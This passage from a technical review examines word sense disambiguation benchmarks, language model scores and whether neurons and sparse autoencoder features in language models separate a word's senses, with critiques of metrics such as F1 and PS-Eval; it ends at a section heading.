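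Merging senses can only raise agreement, so the researchers compared their groups of merged senses with random groups of the same sizes. Their groups raised Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, by 0.20, compared with an average of 0.09 for the random groups. Much of the experts' disagreement was therefore about distinctions between similar senses.

These percentages are lower than they would be for ordinary text. The researchers chose the 363 words because most of a panel of GPT-5.5 variants disagreed with the existing label. The researchers also summarise a 2025 experiment in which a human expert scored 91.25 out of 100 against the existing labels on 400 random words from the same benchmark.

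The disputed cases show why a mismatch between a feature and an inventory can be hard to interpret. WordNet has separate senses of *say* for expressing something in words and for uttering it aloud. The lexicographers disagreed about which sense applied to a quotation in a news story because the text didn't show whether the person had spoken or written. It is hardly a fault for a feature to respond equally to both senses, even though that makes it sense-blind with respect to WordNet.

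Sometimes the label is wrong. An annotator had marked "the past week" as a week starting on Sunday, and all three lexicographers changed it to any period of seven days. A test that paired that sentence, under its original label, with one about another seven-day period would penalise a feature for treating two uses of the same sense alike. The inventory can also lack the right sense. WordNet's only sense for the adjective *mute* describes someone who cannot speak because of hereditary deafness, which doesn't fit a politician who chooses to keep quiet. A feature for deliberate silence would have no matching sense.

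So a mismatch is good evidence against a label only when people reliably distinguish the senses and someone has checked the example sentences. The riverside and lender senses of "bank" meet the first condition, as do most of the senses in CoarseWSD-20. For less clear-cut cases, a recent competition replaced the single correct answer with a rating of how plausible a given sense is in an ambiguous story. *SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026) addresses this task.

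### How a system can score well without disambiguating

The usual WSD score is F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct. Recall, in WSD, is the share of all the test words for which the system gives the correct sense. The two differ only if the system leaves some words unanswered. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

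A language model that answers every question has equal precision and recall, so its F1 is the same as its accuracy.

Accuracy can be misleading because one sense of a word is usually much more common than the others. Suppose a test has 100 sentences containing *bank*, of which 90 are about lenders and 10 are about riversides. One system always answers "lender". Another uses the context and makes some mistakes:

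| | Lender sentences correct | Riverside sentences correct | Accuracy | Average of the two senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "lender" | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 50% |
| Uses the context | 80 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 89% | 89% |

The first system has the higher accuracy even though it gives the same answer for every sentence and so disambiguates nothing. Scoring each sense separately and averaging the results reveals the problem. A feature that responds to every *bank* would likewise seem to be a good detector of lenders on these sentences, since it would be right 90% of the time.

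WSD researchers compare every system with a most-frequent-sense baseline, which always chooses a word's most common sense. In practice this is usually the first sense in WordNet, which orders senses by how often they occur in hand-labelled text such as SemCor. That order does not always match current usage. The first sense of *bank* is the riverside, so the baseline would mislabel nearly every use of the word in a financial newspaper.

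Even so, always choosing the first sense is a strong baseline. *Word Sense Disambiguation* (Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli, 2017) combined five test sets from competitions held between 2001 and 2015 into one evaluation framework with a common format. The baseline scores 65.2 on the framework's 7,253 labelled words. NLP-progress' *Word Sense Disambiguation*, a web page that tracks published results, gives baseline scores from 55.2 to 67.8 for the five sets. For years the best trained systems scored between 79 and 83, about 14 to 18 points above the 65.2 baseline.

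Part of the baseline's score comes from words that have only one sense in WordNet, which no system can get wrong. A corrected version of the benchmark omits these words and the 2007 test set, and has 4,917 words. Philippov and colleagues corrected it further, changing 211 labels and removing 56 words, and named the result lexEN. The baseline scores 61.6 on lexEN.

Rare senses have little effect on any of these totals, so a system can do badly on them and still score well. The systems retrained on GPT-5.5's labels improved by 11.7 to 17.6 points on words whose correct sense was not the first in WordNet, and lost up to 3.3 points on the rest. Their overall gain was much smaller because first senses are common. SemCor's original labels probably contributed to the systems' earlier weakness on other senses. They give the first sense to 73.7% of words, compared with 68.1% in GPT-5.5's version,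 which suggests that annotators chose the first sense too readily.

### How well language models do

Large language models now do much better than older systems. Philippov and colleagues tested 57 of them on lexEN, giving each model a sentence, some of the surrounding text and WordNet's list of senses for the word. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the correct sense 95.6% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%. These differences are too small to be statistically reliable. With the broader senses, all three scored about 98.7%. The best result in the most comprehensive earlier study, from 2025, was 83.2 for GPT-4o on the benchmark before these corrections.

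Better labels account for part of the rise. The same GPT-5.5 answers score 95.6% on lexEN but only 85.4% with the original 2017 labels. This comparison may be somewhat circular, because the lexicographers reviewed only labels that GPT-5.5 had disputed. However, Claude Fable 5, which came out after those labels were selected, gained 3.3 points from lexEN's corrections, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8.

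The models were not just choosing the most frequent sense. The standard prompt listed senses by frequency, so the researchers repeated the test on five model configurations with the senses in random order. Always picking the first option would then have scored 25.2% instead of 61.6%, but the models' accuracy fell by only 0.23 points on average.

On the 307 disputed words that stayed in lexEN after review, the three leading models still chose the lexicographers' sense only 65% to 68% of the time, although they reached about 87% with the broader senses. *Inspicio* (2026), which reviews earlier work before turning to historical languages, reports that accuracy rises strongly with model size and that even the best systems make mistakes on rare or subtle senses.

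Smaller models are much weaker on fine distinctions. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, scored 58.8% on lexEN, below the most-frequent-sense baseline. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, reached 90.1% on the coarser distinctions in CoarseWSD-20 when Zhou and colleagues asked it to explain its reasoning first. Most experiments on features use models of about this size or smaller, so frontier models' scores are a poor guide to how well the models in those experiments tell senses apart, and clear-cut senses are a fairer test.

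Comparing two uses of a word is harder for models than naming the sense of one. Zhou and colleagues turned CoarseWSD-20 into WiC-style pairs and tested six open models, including Llama 3 8B, on both versions. When the models had the same list of senses for both tasks and gave an explanation before answering, they averaged 92.7% at choosing a sense and 84.9% at judging whether two uses shared a sense. They tended to label same-sense pairs as different, and correctly judged only 73.8% of them, compared with 95.4% of the pairs with different senses.

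Some of those apparent errors were reasonable. The researchers also built a set of finer-grained pairs from WordNet. When people examined 140 of the model's answers that the labels marked as wrong, they judged 76 to be correct.

### Why a correct answer doesn't clear a feature

These scores all measure a model's answers. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) points out that such tests don't examine how a model organises its internal representations. A feature reads only one layer, while an answer depends on the whole network, so the two can easily indicate different senses.

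Suppose one feature is active on every occurrence of the word *bank* and another is active in any passage about rivers. Later layers can combine the two to identify a given *bank* as a riverside. The model then answers correctly even though the first feature doesn't distinguish between the word's senses. If that feature is labeled "financial institutions", the label is wrong however often the model answers correctly.

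The timing also differs, because in models like GPT-2 a feature at *bank* cannot use later words in the sentence, while the model answers a WSD prompt after reading the whole sentence and a list of definitions. The model can work out the sense at that later point, using definitions that ordinary text doesn't provide. Philippov and colleagues therefore treat their scores as upper limits on what the models would achieve without the list.

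A wrong answer is equally poor evidence that a model's features ignore sense. People examined 120 of the errors on the CoarseWSD-20 pairs, and in 21 of them the model had correctly explained what the word meant in each sentence but then misjudged whether the meanings matched.

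## Do a model's activations follow the meaning of a word or its spelling?

A model's activations follow both. In the models researchers have tested, *bank* the lender and *bank* the riverside produce more similar activations than *bank* and *lender* do, so spelling has the larger influence. But two uses of *bank* with the same meaning produce activations that are more similar still, so meaning matters too. How much each matters depends on the layer and on whether the model can use the words that follow as context.

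### From one vector per word to one per use

Older programs such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word a single vector, which they learned from the words that appear near it. All the senses of *tie* had to share that vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out how they share it. The vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the senses would have if each had its own spelling:

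$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \cdots$$

Each weight is that sense's share of the word's occurrences. If 80% of the uses of *tie* were about clothing and 20% about drawn matches, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2.

The researchers proved this for a simplified mathematical model of how people produce text, then tested it by inventing ambiguous words. To make each one, they replaced every occurrence of two unrelated words in Wikipedia with one new token, then trained a vector for it. They compared this vector with the predicted sum using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With ten invented words, the similarity was about 0.9. With 30,000, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

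Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to recover the senses from the sum. This method rewrites every word's vector as a combination of at most five directions from a set of about 2,000. (Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to activations inside a language model.) The five directions for *tie* were close to words for clothing, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and, mistakenly, opera singers. The directions were coarser than dictionary senses and more like topics. Still, the method did about as well as non-native speakers of English on a test that mixed a word's real senses with decoys.

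A modern language model still starts with one vector per token, but then changes it according to the context. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much it changes in GPT-2, ELMo and BERT, using self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different sentences. Raw values can be misleading because all the vectors in a layer may point in roughly the same direction. In GPT-2's last layer, even two randomly chosen words have a cosine similarity of almost 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average similarity of random words in the same layer, and the corrected self-similarity fell with depth in all three models.

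This doesn't show that the models were separating senses, because some of the lowest self-similarities belonged to *the*, *of* and *to*, which Ethayarajh doesn't count as polysemous. The variety of a word's contexts seems to affect self-similarity more than the number of its meanings does. So vectors for *bank* show that a model distinguishes the word's senses only if they differ more between senses than between uses in the same sense.

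In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) assigned a sense to each use of a word by finding the most similar labelled use of the same word and copying its sense. With BERT's vectors, this method scored 76.1 on one standard test, compared with 54.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense. They also plotted six senses of *bank*. Some formed clearly separate clusters in BERT but were scattered across the plot in a system called Flair.

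Ait Hou and Hwa cite papers by Ethayarajh and by Wiedemann and colleagues as evidence that contextual vectors cluster by word first and by sense second. Ethayarajh found that a word's vectors in different contexts were still more alike than the vectors of two different words, which fits this claim. Wiedemann and colleagues provide weaker evidence. They mainly found that BERT does separate senses, and they compared only uses of the same word, so they couldn't show whether vectors cluster by word first.

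### Crossing spelling with meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa set the two influences against each other. They paired sentences in four ways, illustrated here with invented examples:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | *bank* in "savings bank" and in "the bank lent her money" | *bank* in "savings bank" and in "river bank" |
| **Different word** | *bank* and *lender* | *bank* and *kick* |

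The pair in the top right should have more similar activations than the pair in the bottom left if activations follow spelling, and less similar ones if they follow meaning. *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* compared homonymy with synonymy in 2021, using English, Portuguese and Spanish words. Ait Hou and Hwa later applied the same comparison to neurons.

The study used 407 words (156 nouns and 251 verbs) from the sense-labelled texts of SemCor. It covered two senses of each word, with 5 to 15 sentences for each sense and about ten on average. The sentences were run through nine models, from BERT-base (110 million parameters) to LLaMA-2-70B (70 billion), and the activations of the MLP neurons were recorded at the chosen word. Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym.

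They required the two senses to have a Wu-Palmer similarity below 0.50. Related senses can pass that test, so the list includes words like *church* along with true homonyms. They report that moving the threshold between 0.35 and 0.65 did not change the pattern. But every pair they used scored 0.22 or less, so lowering the threshold to 0.35 couldn't have removed any.

In all nine models, pairs that shared only a word had more similar activations than pairs that shared only a meaning. Pairs that shared both were the most similar, and pairs that shared neither were the least similar. The pattern also held when Ait Hou and Hwa compared which neurons were active rather than how similar their values were. They found it again in the attention outputs and in a smaller test of three models, which used Wikipedia sentences containing the twenty nouns in CoarseWSD-20.

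### The lexical contribution ratio

To summarise the result, Ait Hou and Hwa define a lexical contribution ratio:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word}} - M_{\text{meaning}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

The $M$ terms are the average similarities of pairs that share only the word, only the meaning, both, or neither. A positive ratio means that sharing a word raises similarity more than sharing a meaning does. Since the formula uses only differences, a general tendency for vectors to point the same way largely cancels out.

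For LLaMA-2-70B, averaged over its 80 layers, $M_{\text{word}}$ is 0.117, $M_{\text{meaning}}$ is 0.076 and the ratio is 0.45. The full range from sharing neither to sharing both is therefore

$$\frac{0.117 - 0.076}{0.45} = \frac{0.041}{0.45} \approx 0.09$$

Suppose that sharing a word adds $w$ to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds $s$, and sharing both adds $w + s$. The ratio is then $(w - s)/(w + s)$, which is zero when the two matter equally. For LLaMA-2-70B, $w$ is about 0.066 and $s$ about 0.025, which gives the ratio of 0.45. Spelling therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of $w + s$, rather than 45%.

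That split is approximate. Ait Hou and Hwa checked whether the two effects add up in this way and found departures of less than 0.04 in every model. They call this small, but 0.04 would be almost half of LLaMA-2-70B's range. Synonyms also rarely have exactly the same meaning, and many are ambiguous themselves, so some of the pairs may share only part of their meaning. That would make spelling look more important than it is.

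The ratio generally falls with depth. In GPT-2 it drops from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, and in LLaMA-2-13B from 0.91 to about 0.26. In some models it rises again after falling. LLaMA-2-13B reaches 0.26 by layer 10 but is back up to 0.48 at layer 20. ELECTRA, which reads in both directions like BERT, falls to 0.25 at layer 6 and ends at 0.54. The ratio stays above zero at every layer of every model. On the CoarseWSD-20 nouns, GPT-2's ratio is higher throughout, falling from 0.98 to 0.57.

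*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) also found that spelling keeps its influence in deep layers, this time in newer models. The researchers tested whole sentences rather than single words, using Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built to measure similarity of meaning. They checked whether a sentence's vector was closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence with similar wording and a different meaning. Errors became less common in deeper layers but didn't disappear. Even the two similarity models struggled when only an attribute or a relation changed, such as a colour or who did what to whom. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify each token from its activations. It did best in the earliest layers, did worst around the middle, and partly recovered later.

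### Does the model add to the effect of spelling?

A word's starting vector already depends on its spelling, so some of this similarity exists before the model processes the word. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the effect is not simply inherited from the starting vectors. They calculated the ratio for those vectors as a baseline, reasoning that a higher ratio inside the model would show this.

Their figures support this only for the first layer, and only in models that read from left to right:

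| Model | Starting vectors | First MLP layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.63 (layer 1) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 (layer 1) |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.52 (layer 5) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.41 (layer 5) |
| BERT-base | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.57 (layer 1) |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.53 (layer 1) |

In these six models, the ratio is below the baseline at every later layer the paper gives figures for. The simpler reading is that the models begin with a strong spelling signal, which context gradually weakens.

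The baseline also shows that the ratio is a poor measure of whether a model separates senses. Before any processing, *bank* has the same vector whatever it means, so $M_{\text{both}}$ and $M_{\text{word}}$ are both 1 if we ignore inflected forms like *banks*. GPT-2's starting vectors have a ratio of 0.71, lower than the 1 we might expect from vectors that ignore sense completely, because synonyms such as *bank* and *lender* already have somewhat similar vectors. The ratio can therefore fall because a model makes synonyms more alike, even if it does nothing to separate the senses of *bank*.

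A more direct test keeps the word fixed and compares $M_{\text{both}}$ with $M_{\text{word}}$. The difference is zero in the starting vectors, so any later difference must come from context. Ait Hou and Hwa found that it was positive at every layer of every model, for both nouns and verbs. The difference can't come from spelling, which is the same on both sides, although they describe it as the core of the lexical confound. It is evidence that activations respond to meaning, or at least to the topics and phrasing that go with each meaning.

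### Individual neurons

Average similarity across thousands of neurons could hide a few that track sense closely. To look for them, Ait Hou and Hwa gave each neuron a sense selectivity index for each word:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the neuron's average activations for the two senses, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is its typical variation among sentences with the same sense. If a neuron averaged 3 for the lender sense and 1 for the riverside sense, with a variation of 0.8, its index would be 2.5. Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron sense-selective if its index is above 2, and sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and it is more active than the median.

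Less than 1% of neurons were sense-selective at any layer of the four smallest models. In GPT-2 the figure was between 0.72% and 0.88%, or roughly 25 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer.

With so few sentences, some neurons will pass or fail by luck. Suppose a neuron ignores sense and its activations follow a normal distribution. With five sentences per sense, it still has about a 1.3% chance of an index above 2. With ten, the chance falls to about 0.03%. Luck could therefore explain every sense-selective neuron for the words with the fewest sentences, but very few for a typical word. (Real activations are often far from normal, so these are only rough guides.)

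The opposite error, missing a neuron that does respond to sense, is more common. Statisticians usually call an index of 0.8 a large effect, but with ten sentences per sense, a neuron with a true index of 0.8 would score below 0.5 about a quarter of the time. Some of the neurons that Ait Hou and Hwa call sense-blind therefore probably respond to sense. Their threshold of 2 for sense-selective neurons is also much stricter than the usual 0.8, although they describe it as conventional. Lowering it to 1.5 roughly doubled the number of sense-selective neurons.

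The index depends on sense labels, so Ait Hou and Hwa also searched, without using those labels, for neurons that detect a word's form. These form detectors respond to a word with consistent strength in every sentence that contains it, and more strongly than to other words. In GPT-2, 67.3% of form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

This result follows partly from the definition. A neuron that responded strongly to one sense of *bank* and weakly to the other would usually respond inconsistently to the word, so it would be unlikely to qualify. The result also needs to be compared with the share of ordinary neurons that are sense-blind. With ten sentences per sense, a neuron that ignored sense would score below 0.5 about 72% of the time, so 67.3% might not be unusual.

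Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the neurons flagged by measures of polysemanticity are mostly detectors of word identity. But the finding that most form detectors ignore sense doesn't imply that most polysemantic neurons are form detectors. Their more relevant evidence is that about 57% of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form rather than involving a truly different concept. They caution that this figure applies only to inputs with ambiguous words.

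Finally, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict either the sense or the word from the activations of one group of neurons:

| Neurons | Accuracy on sense |
|---|---|
| Sense-selective | 91.1% |
| Random | 68.9% |
| Sense-blind | 41.9% |

All three groups identified the word about 85% of the time. The gap between 91.1% and 41.9% may be exaggerated, because Ait Hou and Hwa had sorted the neurons by how well they distinguished the same senses. They tested each probe on a sentence left out of its training, but if that sentence had already helped to choose the neurons, 91.1% is too high and 41.9% is too low. An accuracy below 50% on a choice between two senses also suggests a cause other than missing information, since guessing would do better.

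The result for random neurons is less open to this objection, and it counts against Ait Hou and Hwa's claim that a very sparse group of neurons encodes sense. A random group, nearly all of it outside the sense-selective 1%, predicted the sense well above chance. Information about sense therefore seems to be spread over many neurons, each only slightly selective.

### Clues that come too late

Seven of the nine models process text from left to right, so no neuron at *bank* can respond to "river" in "the bank of the river". If the clue to a word's sense comes after the word in most of its sentences, every neuron at that word will seem unable to distinguish its senses, even if the model's activations distinguish them well by the end of the sentence.

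In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) took sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset and counted a word as having the same meaning in both sentences if the cosine similarity between its activations in the two was above a threshold. They then gave Llama 2 each sentence twice in a row and read the activations for the word in the second copy, when the model had already processed the whole sentence.

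| Where the activations came from | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, sentence given once | 63.6% |
| Llama 2, sentence given twice | 68.1% |
| BERT-large, which reads in both directions | 71.0% |
| Llama 2, end of a prompt asking what the word means | 72.7% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and people reach about 80%. Repeating the sentence raised accuracy by 6.9 points for verbs and 5.9 points for nouns. In this dataset, 19.2% of the target verbs and 14.3% of the target nouns came at the start of the sentence, with no earlier context. Most of Ait Hou and Hwa's words are verbs, so missing context may especially affect their experiment. Running their four conditions on repeated sentences would show how much of the apparent failure to distinguish senses comes from missing context.

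Seeing only part of a sentence is unlikely to fully explain a model's lexical contribution ratio. BERT and ELECTRA can see the whole sentence, and their ratios were still above zero at every layer, with minimums of 0.21 and 0.25.

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared the two types of model more thoroughly in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, which Ait Hou and Hwa cite under the name Lyu. They tested 100 English homonyms in up to 21 models, with ten sentences for each meaning, most of them written by GPT-4o. For each homonym, their score is the similarity between uses with the same meaning minus the similarity between uses with different meanings. They measured similarity as an angle and corrected it for the similarity of random words.

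DeBERTa-v3-large, a 434-million-parameter model that uses context from both sides of a word, separated the meanings most, by 25.3 degrees. The separation was 16.9 degrees for Llama-3.1-8B, which is many times larger, and 9.6 degrees for the smallest GPT-2. RoBERTa-large also uses context from both sides but reached only 13.0 degrees, so having that context doesn't guarantee a large separation. Size made little difference within the Llama and Qwen families, but all of those models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not apply to today's largest models.

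The best layer also varied. It was about a fifth of the way through the larger Llama models, but the last in the two largest GPT-2 models. Liu and colleagues likewise found that Llama 2's lower layers were best. They suggest that the model processes the current word first and then predicts the next one. As evidence, they found that activations one position before the target word indicated its meaning steadily better in deeper layers, as expected if those layers help predict the next word.

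### Homonyms, related senses and human judgements

If models treated homonyms differently from words with related senses, a test that mixed the two would be hard to interpret.

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found no such difference. They compared homonyms with words that have gained related meanings over time, such as *mouse* the animal and *mouse* the device, in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The representations of a word's two uses moved apart up to the middle layers and then partly came back together. For homonyms in GPT-2, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) averaged 0.07 in the early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.17 in the late ones. For the other words, it averaged 0.06, 0.19 and 0.15.

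But these words are not a good sample of polysemy. The animal and the device are much further apart in meaning than the bird and meat senses of *chicken*, so the experiment does not show how models treat close senses. The homonyms also included *bear*, a noun in one sentence and a verb in the other. Ma and colleagues found that models separate meanings more easily when the parts of speech differ, so grammar may account for some of the distance.

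A bigger weakness is that Scott and colleagues didn't compare two uses of a word with the same meaning. Ethayarajh's results for *the* and *of* suggest that any word's vectors will differ between two unrelated sentences. Scott and colleagues included a control with reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". Distances were much smaller for these, with a median of 0.22 in Llama's middle layers compared with 0.55 for homonyms. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, so the control rules out an effect of position but not of different surrounding words. In one of the study's example sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue to the meaning comes after *bank*.

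The study also found that in the late layers, the two vectors for a word moved closer together while the model's predictions of the next word kept moving apart. When the researchers copied the vector from one sentence into the other in a late layer, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those for the first sentence. This is partly inevitable, because the vector at the last layer determines the prediction, but it shows that two vectors can be fairly close by cosine similarity and still differ in a way that affects the model's predictions. Ait Hou and Hwa's ratio relies on cosine similarity, so it could miss such differences.

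*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, cosine similarity hardly distinguished pairs of synonyms from pairs of antonyms, but probes could pick out the antonyms. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the probes used activations from words in a prompt.

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) train a model on a single altered sentence and see which other sentences the change affects, instead of measuring similarity between vectors. For example, they might train it to prefer a made-up use of *glam* to *duck* in "A duck quacks". If the model represents the animal separately, it should then prefer *glam* more in other sentences about the animal than in sentences about ducking out of the way. In their word-sense test, which used CoarseWSD-20, they report that the change spread selectively in trained models but not in untrained ones.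 The models in this test all read in both directions, so they could use clues that came after the word. The method shows that a distinction exists somewhere in the model, but not which neurons or layers are responsible.

Comparing models with people avoids having to divide every word into fixed senses. Haber and Poesio collected graded ratings for this reason. According to Ma and colleagues, Haber and Poesio found that cosine similarity distinguishes the uses of ambiguous words, but much less sharply than people do. Trott and Bergen found a similar gap with *RAW-C* (2021), a set of English sentence pairs with human ratings of how related two uses of a word are. People rated two uses as more related when they shared a sense, and the distances between the uses' vectors in BERT and ELMo did not fully account for this.

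*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) repeated this kind of comparison at every layer of a range of models. Some models predicted the ratings much better than others, but none exceeded the level of agreement between human raters. Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024) built a similar set of sentences for Spanish nouns and again found that the distance between uses changed from layer to layer, in ways that depended on the model. So if a feature fails to separate two senses at one layer, another feature a few layers away may separate them.

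## Do sparse autoencoder features separate the senses of a word?

In small models, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features separate the senses of a word only partly. Minegishi and colleagues designed a test of this for SAEs, called PS-Eval. On this test, with an openly available SAE for GPT-2 small, the strongest feature on an ambiguous word was the same in 94% of sentence pairs where the word kept its meaning, and in 62% of pairs where the meaning changed.

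### How PS-Eval works

PS-Eval consists of 1,112 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset (WiC). Both sentences in a pair share a word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. Minegishi and colleagues kept only words that are a single token in GPT-2 small. One different-meaning pair for *space* is "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether" and "The space between his teeth". A same-meaning pair combines the sentence about teeth with "They stopped at an open space in the jungle".

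The researchers add a fragment that repeats the word, so the model receives "The space between his teeth. The space means", and they record the features at the second *space* rather than the first. By then the model has processed the whole sentence, so clues that came after the word can affect the result. In Ait Hou and Hwa's experiments on neurons, left-to-right models could not use these later clues.

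For each sentence, the researchers note which feature is most active at that position. They then compare the two top features in each pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same top feature** | true positive | false positive |
| **Different top features** | false negative | true negative |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same meaning.

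Minegishi and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the top features represent. This method multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to show which tokens the feature makes more likely. In the astronaut example, the top feature promoted *flight*, *plane*, *shuttle* and *gravity*. In the teeth example, the top feature promoted *Layout*, *occupied* and *vacated*, but also *shuttle*. The difference between the lists fits the two meanings of *space*.

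The results for *ball* are less clear. In "The ball rolled into the corner pocket", the top feature promoted *handler*, *player* and *players*, which suit a ball used in sport. In a sentence about a dance, it promoted the fragments *oons*, *istics* and *park*, which complete *balloons*, *ballistics* and *ballpark*. This list looks much more like the output of a feature for the spelling *ball* than a sign of a social gathering, which is how Minegishi and colleagues interpret *park*. If so, the SAE has a feature for the sporting sense, but its top feature for the dance represents only the spelling. The pair still counts as a success in PS-Eval, because the two top features differ.

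### What the scores show

Minegishi and colleagues ran PS-Eval on three SAEs that other researchers had released. The last two rows of this table show what an SAE would score if it always had the same top feature, or picked one at random:

| SAE | Recall | Specificity | Recall + specificity − 1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
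| Pythia 70M | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Always the same feature | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Random feature | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Recall plus specificity minus 1 measures how well an SAE separates meanings. This is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top feature minus the share of different-meaning pairs that do. A perfect SAE would score 1, and one whose top feature ignored meaning would score 0. GPT-2 small scores 0.94 − 0.62 = 0.32, and Gemma scores 0.74 − 0.70 = 0.04. With 556 pairs of each kind, the standard error of Gemma's score is nearly 0.03, so the Gemma and Pythia results are compatible with no separation.

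F1 gives a more flattering picture. An SAE with the same top feature for every sentence would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 would be

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.667$$

The Gemma and Pythia SAEs fall short of even that score. GPT-2's 0.73 is only a little above it.

These results don't show that larger models have worse features. The Pythia SAE uses the output of an attention layer, while the other two use the residual stream. The Gemma SAE comes from layer 20 of 26, where the activations may carry more information about the next word than about the current one. A feature that predicts a verb after "The space" could easily be the strongest in both sentences.

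Perfect accuracy is also too high a standard, since people agree with WiC's labels only about 80% of the time. The GPT-2 SAE has an accuracy of 66%, roughly halfway between guessing and human performance.

### Layers, components and activation functions

For their other comparisons, Minegishi and colleagues trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small. The default SAE has 24,576 features and reads layer 4.

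They found that specificity rose from about layer 6 onwards, although the SAEs for deeper layers had larger reconstruction errors and more active features. They conclude that deeper layers distinguish meanings better. But specificity also rises if the top feature simply varies more from sentence to sentence, and they warn against relying on specificity alone.

Their figures for layers 4 and 6 allow a fuller comparison. PS-Eval has equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, so specificity follows from recall $r$ and precision $p$:

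$$\text{specificity} = 1 - \frac{r(1-p)}{p}$$

At layer 4, recall is 0.90 and precision is 0.66, so specificity is 0.53. At layer 6, recall is 0.81 and specificity is 0.61. The separation score is therefore 0.44 at layer 4 and 0.42 at layer 6. The layer 6 SAE had different top features more often for both kinds of pair, but it separated meanings no better.

The same problem affects a comparison of the parts of layer 4. An SAE for the attention output had much higher specificity than SAEs for the MLP output or the residual stream, but a lower F1. Minegishi and colleagues infer that attention helps to distinguish the senses of a word. That must be true, since only attention brings in information from neighbouring words, but the result doesn't show that features of the attention output separate senses better than other features do.

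The researchers also compared activation functions, the rules that decide which features stay active. Besides ReLU, they tried TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest values, and JumpReLU, which sets values below a threshold to zero. In the version of JumpReLU shown here, the SAE learns the threshold during training. The last two columns are calculated from recall and precision:

| Activation function, layer 4 | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity | Accuracy |
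|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.903 | 0.659 | 0.762 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| TopK, $k = 384$ | 0.620 | 0.694 | 0.655 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| TopK, $k = 192$ | 0.754 | 0.522 | 0.617 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| TopK, $k = 96$ | 0.881 | 0.525 | 0.649 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Minegishi and colleagues rank the activation functions by F1, with ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK last. They conclude that designs with a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction error don't necessarily separate meanings better. ReLU also has the highest accuracy. But JumpReLU comes second because its top feature is the same for both members of almost every pair, which gives it the same F1 as ignoring meaning altogether. TopK with $k = 384$ has a lower F1 than JumpReLU but separates meanings far better, at least at layer 4. At layer 6, TopK's accuracy drops to about 0.52, so these results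 are too unstable to rank JumpReLU and TopK against each other.

The figures are also inconsistent. The recall and precision for the ReLU SAE at layer 4 imply an accuracy of 0.72, but another table gives 0.66 for what seems to be the same SAE. The two values may come from different training runs. Either way, a gap of a few points between two of these SAEs is little evidence that one is better.

### How far can PS-Eval be trusted?

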